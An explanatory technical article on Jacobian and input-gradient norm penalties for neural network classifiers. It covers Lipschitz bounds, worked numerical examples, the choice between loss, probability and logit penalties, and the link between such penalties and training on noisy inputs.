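# Input-gradient and Jacobian norm penalties in neural network training

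## How a network's output responds to small changes in its input

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. A slight change in the input changes the scores, sometimes by a surprising amount. A well-chosen perturbation too small for a person to notice can switch the predicted class. Input-gradient and Jacobian norm penalties are a way of training networks to respond less sharply. They add to the training objective a term that grows with the size of the network's derivatives with respect to its input, taken at the training examples. Drucker and LeCun published the idea in 1991 under the name double backpropagation. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) write in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that they were among several groups who later rediscovered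 it independently.

### The classifier and its training

Call the input $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and the scores $z = f(x)$, a vector of $C$ numbers for $C$ classes. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, and the class with the largest logit gets the largest probability.

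The network computes $f$ in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a nonlinear function, called the activation, to each component of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit (one component of a layer) is *active* when its ReLU receives a positive number.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy. For an example whose correct class is $y$, this loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The loss is close to zero when $p_y is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the derivative of the average loss with respect to each weight and bias, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step normally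 uses a small random batch of examples. Backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first.

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. A *regularizer* is an extra term in the loss that favours some of these settings over others, and a coefficient $\lambda$, the penalty weight, sets its strength. The most familiar regularizer is weight decay, which adds the sum of the squared weights.

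### Derivatives with respect to the input

Gradient descent uses derivatives with respect to the weights, with the data held fixed. The chain rule also gives derivatives with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, and these measure sensitivity to small changes in the input.

The *input gradient* of a number, usually the loss but possibly a single logit, is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each component of $x$. The *Jacobian* of the logits is the $C \times n$ matrix with entries $J_{ci} = \partial z_c / \partial x_i$, so each row is the input gradient of one logit. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) gives the Jacobian's size as 1,000 by 150,528, or about 150 million entries per image.

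The Jacobian matters because of the first-order Taylor expansion, from which Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, begin. For a small perturbation $\epsilon$,

$$f(x + \epsilon) = f(x) + J(x)\,\epsilon + O(\|\epsilon\|^2).$$

When $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore the last term, the change in the logits is the Jacobian times the perturbation. If the Jacobian's entries are small, the logits therefore change little near $x$, although the expansion does not determine how far from $x$ this holds.

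Two measures of a matrix's size are common in this subject. The *Frobenius norm* $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The *spectral norm* $\|J\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's Euclidean length. If the spectral norm at $x$ is 3, a perturbation of length 0.01 moves the logits by at most about 0.03, and in at least one direction it moves them that far.

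Singular values connect the two. Every matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, by factors $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its singular values. The spectral norm is $\sigma_1$ alone, while the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$. If $r$ of the singular values are nonzero ($r$ is the rank of the matrix), it follows that

$$\|J\|_2 \;\le\; \|J\|_F \;\le\; \sqrt{r}\,\|J\|_2.$$

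The rank of the logit Jacobian cannot exceed the number of classes, so its Frobenius norm is at most 3.2 times its spectral norm with ten classes and at most 32 times with a thousand. The Frobenius norm is also an upper bound on the spectral norm, so a penalty that reduces it lowers that bound, and it is much easier to compute. Varga and colleagues accept it as a substitute for these reasons. They also caution, rightly it seems, that penalties on the absolute values and on the squares of the weights stay within a constant factor of each other too, yet lead to very different solutions.

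### Local and global Lipschitz constants

The Jacobian describes the network at one point. A *Lipschitz constant* describes it over a region, as the largest ratio of output change to input change for any two points $u$ and $v$ in that region:

$$K = \sup_{u \ne v} \frac{\|f(u) - f(v)\|_2}{\|u - v\|_2}.$$

The Lipschitz constant is local if the points come from a limited region and global if they can be any inputs. When the region shrinks to a single point $x$, the local constant is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at $x$, and the global constant is the supremum of these norms over all inputs (Nair, 2025, *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*).

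Along the straight line from input $u$ to input $v$, each short step changes the output by at most the step's length times the spectral norm of the Jacobian at that point. The total change is therefore at most the distance from $u$ to $v$ times the largest spectral norm on the line. For softmax, many earlier papers took the global Lipschitz constant to be 1, but Nair proved that it is 1/2, so the probabilities never move more than half as far as the logits do.

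ReLU networks have kinks, where a unit switches between active and inactive and the Jacobian does not exist. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed that the local Lipschitz constant can still be related to the Jacobian norm by using a generalized Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of them. They also showed that applying the chain rule at a kink can give the wrong derivative. Their example, $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, returns 2 at zero. They proved that the chain rule gives a valid answer for almost every setting of a ReLU network's weights, so kinks are a minor problem in practice.

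### The product of the layers' norms

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's global Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. This in effect rules out an exact method that stays fast as networks grow.

An upper bound is cheap, though. If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most $K_1$ and the next by at most $K_2$, the two in sequence stretch them by at most $K_1 K_2$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the remaining steps. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, since the bias shifts both points equally and drops out. ReLU's constant is 1. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ this gives

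$$K \;\le\; \|W_L\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2.$$

This method does not cover every architecture. Standard dot-product attention, the core operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

Where the product does apply, it can be far too high. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the product exceeded the largest Jacobian norm among 200,000 images by about 40 orders of magnitude. The largest norm in a sample is only a lower limit on the true constant, so this comparison alone does not show that the product is too high. But they also trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem, where they could cover the whole input square with a million points. The largest norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over the dense sample, while the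 layer product was 389.1.

Misalignment between layers accounts for part of the excess. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. An activation only rescales components one by one, so it can do little to align these directions. Scaman and Virmaux analyzed an idealized case with random directions and layers that each have one dominant singular value. Each activation then inflates the bound by a factor of about $\pi$, so the bound is roughly 100 times too high for five linear layers with four activations between them.

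The product also does not depend on which units are active. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme case in which $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0, but the product is a million. More generally, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the bound holds for any activation whose constant is 1. It therefore does not use the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1.

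### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show all of these quantities taking different values. Let the first layer have the weight matrix $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, which multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second alone. Then comes ReLU, then a second layer with the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$. There are no biases. The network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \big(4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\; 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

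The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so the layers have norms 4 and 2 and the product bound is 8. The Jacobian depends only on which units are active, that is, on the signs of the two coordinates:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Jacobian | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | diag(4, 2) | 4 | $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$ |
| positive | negative | diag(4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
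| negative | positive | diag(0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| negative | negative | diag(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The largest spectral norm in the table is 4, so the global Lipschitz constant is 4. The inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ attain it because they are 1 apart and their outputs, $(4, 2)$ and $(8, 2)$, are 4 apart. The sensitivity doesn't reach the layer product of 8 at any input, because the first layer stretches one coordinate and the second layer stretches the other. At an input with a negative first coordinate and a positive second coordinate, the sensitivity is only 2. Where both units are active, the Frobenius norm is slightly larger than the spectral norm because it also counts the weaker direction.

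One problem with the product of the layers' spectral norms is that it depends on how the weights express the function. Doubling a unit's outgoing weights while halving its incoming ones does not change the function a ReLU network computes, but it can change the product. The weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2, 2)$ give the same $f$ as $\mathrm{diag}(4000, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.001, 2)$. The first pair has a product of 4, which here is the true Lipschitz constant, while the second has a product of 8,000.

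Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits. A 31-second search for a good rescaling reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94. A more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization, reached 17.88 in nearly five minutes. The simple product therefore need not be very loose for a small network, and they argue that training the network to keep it small can remove much of the slack.

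### Penalizing the derivative at the training examples

Jacobian penalties take another route. They leave the global constant alone and add to the loss the size of the derivative at the points where the data lie. In the form that Hoffman and colleagues use, training on $N$ examples minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|J(x_i)\|_F^2,$$

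where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss. In practice each training step takes both averages over a small batch.

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, gave a theoretical reason to focus on the training examples. They derived a bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new data that depends on the *margin*, the distance from a training example to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. They then bounded the margin using the Jacobian's spectral norm near the training examples, with no direct dependence on the network's depth or width.

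The Jacobian at a point depends on the function, not on the weights used to express it, so all three pairs of matrices in the example have the same Jacobians and incur the same penalty. Constraining each layer's spectral norm also lowers the Jacobian's norm, but only by lowering an upper bound on it. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) argues that this may limit the network's performance more than necessary.

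Averaging the norm over the training examples gives no guarantee about other inputs. If every training example in the worked example had a negative first coordinate and a positive second one, the average squared Frobenius norm would be 4 whether the weight on the first coordinate was 4 or 4,000. Real training sets are less lopsided, and whether keeping the norm small at the training examples also keeps it small between them is largely an empirical question.

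For a linear model the penalty turns out to be something familiar. Let $z = Wx + b$. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$ is $W$ at every input, so averaging over the training examples changes nothing, and the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|W\|_F^2,$$

half of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. This is ordinary weight decay, as both Hoffman and colleagues and Varga and colleagues point out. Its gradient with respect to $W$ is $\lambda W$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ on top of the usual update, which is where the name comes from. The difference between local and global disappears as well, since every Lipschitz constant of a linear model equals $\|W\|_2$. The choice of norm still matters. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) notes that weight decay reduces the sum of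 all the squared singular values, whereas a spectral penalty acts on the largest one only.

With even one ReLU layer, weight decay and the Jacobian penalty differ. In the worked example, the squared weights sum to $16 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 22$ for any data. Rewriting the same function with the weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2, 2)$ lowers that sum to 13, so weight decay penalises the second version less. The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is the same for both versions at any given input, and is 20, 16, 4 or 0 depending on where that input lies.

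## Penalizing the loss gradient, the probabilities or the logits

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities and its probabilities into a loss, and one can penalize the input derivatives at any of these three stages. The Jacobian penalty described so far uses the logits, but the oldest version uses the loss. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added to the ordinary training error a second term that depends on the Jacobian, so that small changes in an input image would change the output less. Their aim was a character recognizer that made fewer mistakes on new images. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, write the added term as the squared norm of the error's input gradient, so with penalty weight $\lambda$ the objective for one example is

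$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\|_2^2.$$

They regard this as combining two familiar regularizers, weight decay and training on noisy inputs. Like weight decay, it needs no random sampling, but it acts on the derivatives. Another early proposal, *Curvature-driven Smoothing in Back-propagation Neural Networks* (1992), also used an error measure that depends on the network's derivatives, and a single number controlled its effect.

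Most of the later work was instead motivated by the discovery that tiny deliberate perturbations can mislead a network. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) arrived at the loss-gradient penalty for this reason in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* and called it DataGrad. Their version allows several losses, each with its own penalty and weight. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) knew the original work, which used a quadratic loss (the squared difference between output and target), and restated the penalty for cross-entropy in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*.

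Sokolić and colleagues started from their theory of margins and penalized the Jacobian of the network's final output. Their last layer was a softmax, so this is the Jacobian of the probabilities. Their bound contains the spectral norm, but differentiating that norm requires a singular value decomposition for every example, so they used the Frobenius norm instead. Varga and colleagues borrowed the idea from a gradient penalty for generative networks and found the older papers only afterwards, which they attributed partly to how rarely these papers cite each other.

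### Relatives with a different target

Some related methods include input derivatives in the objective but don't try to make them small in every direction. In *Tangent Prop*, also from 1991, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, including Le Cun, choose the directions by hand. To make a digit recognizer insensitive to rotation, they rotate the image by a very small angle, subtract the original pixel by pixel and divide by the angle. The result is a vector $t$, the direction in which the image moves as it begins to rotate. The outputs change along $t$ at the rate $Jt$, and the penalty is $\|Jt\|_2^2$, summed over the chosen transformations.

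The largest set of transformations in the tangent propagation experiments had six, including shifts, rotations and expansions. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 independent directions, so at least 250 remain unpenalized, presumably including those that turn a 3 into an 8. A Jacobian penalty shrinks the network's response in every direction, including these. However, tangent propagation requires someone to know in advance which changes should not matter.

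*Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011) applied the same Frobenius penalty to the Jacobian of an autoencoder's encoder. An autoencoder is trained without labels. Its encoder maps the input to a vector $h$ of hidden values, and its decoder reconstructs the input from $h$. The penalty alone would favour a constant $h$, but the decoder could not reconstruct different inputs from the same $h$, so the reconstruction error counteracts the penalty.

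With sigmoid units, which squash any number into the range from 0 to 1, the derivative of $h_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is $h_i(1-h_i)W_{ij}$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$. The penalty is then

$$\|J_h\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2.$$

A sigmoid encoder can reduce its Jacobian norm by shrinking its weights or by pushing its units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. A linear encoder can only shrink its weights. Rifai and colleagues counted a unit as saturated if its value was below 0.05 or above 0.95. On the MNIST handwritten digits, 86% of the units in the contractive autoencoder were saturated, compared with 50% in a plain autoencoder and 13% in one with weight decay. The penalty evidently worked largely through saturation. Softmax also saturates, which affects the penalties on the loss gradient and the probabilities but not the one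 on the logits.

A third group of methods matches derivatives to known values. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, train a network to reproduce both the outputs and the input derivatives of a target function. This is practical when the target is a neural network, as in distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Flake and Pearlmutter had earlier shown that a network can learn from derivatives alone. They trained a network with ten hidden units on 100 values of the derivative of $\sin(3x) + \tfrac12\sin(10x)$. It reproduced the derivative very accurately but the function poorly, because a derivative doesn't determine a function's overall height. Varga and colleagues stress that ordinary classification provides no target derivatives, and call it counterintuitive that pushing the derivatives towards zero should help anyway.

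### From the logits to the loss

Write $J_p$ for the Jacobian of the probabilities, the $C \times n$ matrix with entries $\partial p_c / \partial x_i$. The three penalties for one example are

$$R_{\text{loss}} = \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2^2, \qquad R_{\text{prob}} = \|J_p\|_F^2, \qquad R_{\text{logit}} = \|J\|_F^2.$$

Only the first depends on the correct label, so in principle one could apply the other two to unlabelled data as well.

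With cross-entropy, both $R_{\text{loss}}$ and $R_{\text{prob}}$ turn out to be the logit Jacobian seen through a filter that depends on the predicted probabilities. For the loss, substitute the softmax formula into $-\log p_y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -z_y + \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}.$$

Differentiate with respect to one logit $z_c$. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_c$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $c$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the vector with a one in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Then

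$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbf{y}_c .$$

The input affects the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} (p_c - \mathbf{y}_c)\, J_{ci}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J^\top (p - \mathbf{y}).$$

Varga and colleagues prove this identity and describe the loss-gradient penalty as a projection of the logit Jacobian. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $J$, with the prediction errors as weights. If one rival class $k$ has nearly all the probability not assigned to the correct class $y$, the sum is close to $(1 - p_y)$ times the difference between row $k$ and row $y$. The penalty then mainly limits how fast the rival's logit can rise relative to the correct one as the input changes.

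For the probabilities, differentiate softmax itself. The quotient rule gives $\partial p_a / \partial z_b = -p_a p_b$ when $a$ and $b$ are different classes and $p_a - p_a^2$ when they are the same. In matrix form, as Sokolić and colleagues also have it,

$$J_p = \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\, J .$$

Nair showed that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so multiplying a vector by the matrix in brackets at least halves its length. The probability penalty is therefore at most a quarter of the logit penalty, and usually far less.

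Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes these penalties in one general form, as a function of $J^\top v$, where $v$ has one entry per output. Setting $v = p - \mathbf{y}$ gives the loss gradient. If $v$ has a one in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere, $J^\top v$ is the input gradient of logit $c$, and summing the squared norms over all $C$ such vectors gives the squared Frobenius norm of $J$. A random $v$ gives an estimate of that norm that takes less computation, and later work often uses it. For the quadratic loss, $v$ is twice the difference between output and target, so Drucker and Le Cun's original penalty also multiplies the Jacobian by the error.

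### How confidence shrinks the penalty

Suppose a network has two inputs, two classes and the logit Jacobian $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$. The first class is correct, and the network assigns it a probability of 0.9, so $p = (0.9, 0.1)$.

The logit penalty is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, whatever the probabilities are. For the loss gradient, $p - \mathbf{y} = (-0.1, 0.1)$, and multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $(-0.2, 0.1)$, whose squared norm is 0.05. For the probabilities, the softmax matrix has 0.09 on its diagonal and $-0.09$ off it, so

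$$J_p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & -0.09 \\ -0.09 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & -0.09 \\ -0.18 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a squared Frobenius norm of 0.081. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities with $J$ held fixed.

| Probability of the correct class | Logit penalty | Probability penalty | Loss-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
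| 0.01 | 5 | 0.00098 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.081 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.00098 | 0.0005 |

Raising the correct class's probability $p_y$ from 0.9 to 0.99 divides the loss-gradient penalty by a hundred, even if the logits stay just as sensitive to the input. The loss gradient's norm is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)\,\|J\|_2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input, so its square shrinks with $(1 - p_y)^2$. An example at 0.5 contributes as much to the penalty as 2,500 equally sensitive examples at 0.99. Late in training, when the network fits most examples confidently, the penalty acts almost entirely on the few it doesn't yet fit confidently.

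The probability penalty shrinks in the same way, but it also shrinks when the network is confidently wrong. The loss gradient stays large in that case because it equals the input gradient of $p_y$ divided by $-p_y$, and $p_y$ is small for a badly misclassified example.

A network can lower its loss-gradient penalty by becoming more confident, even as its logits become more sensitive to the input. Suppose the two-class model multiplies all its logits by two, which leaves every decision boundary in place. The Jacobian becomes $\mathrm{diag}(4, 2)$ and the logit penalty rises from 5 to 20. But the probability of the correct class also rises, from 0.9 to about 0.988, which outweighs the larger Jacobian and reduces the loss-gradient penalty from 0.05 to 0.003. Cross-entropy falls too, from 0.105 to 0.012, so scaling up the logits on this correctly classified example lowers both terms of the objective.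 Something else, such as weight decay, has to limit their growth.

The logit penalty has the opposite weakness, so it is not simply the better measure. Halving all the logits cuts it from 5 to 1.25, again without moving a decision boundary. The difference is that halving them also raises the cross-entropy, from 0.105 to 0.288, which discourages the change. One can also defend the fading of the loss-gradient penalty by arguing that a correctly classified example can tolerate a larger Jacobian when the correct class has a large lead over the others. But how well that lead protects the example depends on the size of the Jacobian, which the penalty no longer controls much once it has faded.

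Ross and Doshi-Velez describe a variant that does not fade in this way. It replaces $\mathbf{y}$ with equal weights of $1/C$ on all classes, so the projection becomes $J^\top(p - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In the two-class example, its squared norm is zero when the network is completely undecided and grows with confidence, reaching 0.8 at a probability of 0.9 and 1.2 at 0.99. Ross and Doshi-Velez still used the ordinary loss gradient in their main experiments because it gave the best robustness.

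### Setting the penalty weight

The weight $\lambda$ of a penalty that shrinks during training is hard to choose in advance. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, note that Drucker and Le Cun's penalty has little or no effect once classification is good, and that $\lambda$ must be large to compensate. But a value large enough to matter at the end of training can be far too large at the beginning, when the errors are large.

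In practice, Varga and colleagues found that only the loss-gradient penalty needed careful tuning among the regularizers they compared. They tried 14 weights for it, from 0.0003 to 100, and nine for the logit penalty (in its random-projection form), from 0.0001 to 1. The best loss-gradient weight was usually 50 on MNIST with 2,000 training examples, 1 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) with 2,000 examples, and 0.01 on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where they did a single run per weight. The best logit weight was mostly between 0.01 and 0.05 on MNIST, 0.003 on the small CIFAR-10 set and 0.0001 on the full one. It therefore varied by a factor of a few hundred, compared with 5,000 for the loss-gradient weight.

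They suggest that the sensitivity is probably due to the vanishing, and that the weight has to make the penalty vanish neither too quickly nor too slowly. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they added a confidence penalty, a separate regularizer that discourages very confident predictions on the training examples, the best weight for the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST fell from 50 to 10. Less confident predictions keep the loss gradient larger, so a smaller weight should suffice.

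Too large a penalty weight $\lambda$ badly hurts accuracy. In one series of runs, accuracy rose with $\lambda$ up to about 20 and then collapsed, and the amount of weight decay did not change where this happened. The point of collapse must depend on the setup, since 50 was the best weight in other MNIST runs by the same researchers.

The same runs give mixed evidence on whether networks avoid the penalty by enlarging their logits. With weight decay, the sum of the squared weights grew with $\lambda$ until the collapse, as one would expect if they did, but without weight decay it shrank. Varga and colleagues conclude instead that a penalty computed only at the training points changes a property of the whole network.

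The choice of $\lambda$ also depends on the purpose. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks with a range of $\lambda$ values and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation images perturbed to fool another network, provided it was still at least 97% as accurate on unperturbed images. Someone interested only in accuracy on unperturbed images might choose a different value.

### Logits or probabilities

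Varga and colleagues compared the full logit and probability penalties on MNIST with 2,000 training examples. They averaged ten runs, each on a different random training set, and tested on 10,000 images. Mean test accuracy was 97.76% with the logit penalty and 97.63% with the probability penalty, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15 points. The difference, equal to 13 test images, was not statistically significant. The random-projection form of the logit penalty reached 97.79%, and its advantage over the probability penalty was the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

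They conclude that penalizing the logits is better than penalizing the probabilities, because the penalty's gradients with respect to the weights become small when the derivatives pass through softmax. This shrinking does occur, since the softmax matrix approaches zero as any one probability approaches one. They also found that the probability penalty did worse than the other regularizers at every size of MNIST training set they tried. These results come from one small network on one easy dataset, however. The loss-gradient penalty fades in much the same way on well-fitted examples, yet it did best in those MNIST comparisons, so fading alone cannot explain why the probability penalty came last. The probability penalty is also weak on confident mistakes, which may matter more.

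On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 examples, the logit penalty instead beat the loss-gradient penalty. Varga and colleagues suspect this happened because they tuned the loss-gradient penalty imprecisely. If so, the practical reason to penalize the logits is that a poorly chosen penalty weight does less harm.

### L1, L2 and squared norms

All three penalties so far use the squared L2 norm, which is the sum of the squared derivatives. The alternatives are the L2 norm, which is the square root of that sum, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. For the loss gradient $g = (-0.2, 0.1)$ in the worked example, the squared L2 norm is 0.05, the L2 norm is about 0.22 and the L1 norm is 0.3.

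The choice of norm determines how strongly the penalty pushes each component of the gradient towards zero. Ororbia and colleagues give the derivative with respect to $g_i$ for two of the cases. For the squared L2 norm it is $2g_i$, so in the example the first component gets twice the push of the second, and the push shrinks to zero as the component does. For the L1 norm it is the sign of $g_i$, which has the same size for a large component as for a tiny one. An L1 penalty can therefore drive small components to zero, whereas a squared penalty acts mostly on the large ones. The plain L2 norm is in between, with derivative $g_i / \|g\|_2$. It pushes harder on larger components, but its total strength stays the same however small the gradient becomes.

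Leaving out the square also slows the fading, but doesn't stop it. When the probability of the correct class in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared norm falls by a factor of 100, while the L1 and L2 norms fall only by a factor of 10. The drawback is that neither unsquared norm has a derivative at zero, where the squared norm is smooth.

The norm also corresponds to a type of perturbation. To first order, an attacker can raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ if each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, or by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ if the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited to $\varepsilon$. Ororbia and colleagues point out that the signs in the L1 derivative are the perturbation used by the fast gradient sign method, a common one-step attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the L1 norm can be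 from 1 to 28 times the L2 norm, so a value of $\lambda$ chosen for one is of little use for the other.

Seck and colleagues chose L1 for this reason. They also applied it to the input gradient of each output separately, not to that of the loss, so that a small error would no longer multiply the penalty. Their term is the sum of the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries:

$$\lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |J_{ci}|.$$

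To save time in their experiments with adversarial training, they summed the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to each pixel before taking absolute values. This penalty is much weaker because derivatives of opposite sign cancel. For softmax probabilities, which always sum to one, it would be zero at every input.

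## What the penalties approximate: noisy inputs, worst-case inputs and wider margins

An input-derivative penalty is usually meant to approximate another training objective, such as training on noisy copies of the inputs, training on the most harmful perturbation within some distance, or pushing the decision boundary away from the training examples. For small perturbations, all of these lead to a derivative penalty, though not always the same one, and the approximations fail for different reasons.

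### Adding noise to the inputs

By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that adding new random noise to each training input every time it is used can improve a network's generalization. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) connected this to derivative penalties, classically called Tikhonov regularization.

Take the squared error $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\|f(x) - t\|_2^2$, where $t$ is the target, and add to $x$ a noise vector $\xi$ whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. To second order, output $k$ becomes

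$$f_k(x+\xi) \approx f_k(x) + \sum_i J_{ki}\,\xi_i + \frac12 \sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

Write $r_k = f_k(x) - t_k$ for the residual. Subtracting $t_k$, squaring and keeping terms up to second order in the noise gives

$$r_k^2 + 2 r_k \sum_i J_{ki}\,\xi_i + \Big(\sum_i J_{ki}\,\xi_i\Big)^2 + r_k \sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

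Now average over the noise. The term linear in $\xi$ vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The product $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ when $i = j$ and to zero otherwise. Summing over the outputs and halving,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(x+\xi) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|J(x)\|_F^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k r_k \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The first addition is exactly the Jacobian penalty, with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.01. The other addition multiplies each residual by the curvature of the corresponding output. (Bishop's printed formula has a stray factor of ½ on this term. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, have the right coefficient.)

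The curvature term can be negative, in which case training with noise favours higher curvature, which the Jacobian penalty ignores. Suppose a network with one input and one output computes $f(x) = 1 - 5x^2$ near a training example at $x = 0$ whose target is 0. The slope at the example is zero, so the Jacobian penalty is also zero. But the function peaks there and the prediction is too high, so noise moves the input to points where the prediction is closer to the target. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.45, and a somewhat sharper peak would lower it further. Rifai and colleagues warn that noise could push a network whose predictions overshoot or undershoot on average towards very high curvature.

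### When the curvature term drops out

Bishop's main result is that, under some conditions, the curvature term is negligible at the end of training. Without input noise, the squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average target for each input. Small noise shifts this best function only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so at the new minimum the average residual for a given input is also of order $\sigma^2$. The curvature term multiplies this average by another factor of $\sigma^2$, which makes it of order $\sigma^4$, small enough to drop. This holds even if individual residuals are large, as they are when the targets are noisy, because only their average for each input matters.

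This result applies only to minimizers. At other weights the two objectives generally differ, and they may differ a lot early in training, when the residuals are large. The argument also assumes plentiful data and a network flexible enough to represent the average target. In a finite training set where each input occurs once, the average target is that example's target, so the network has to fit the examples closely before the term vanishes.

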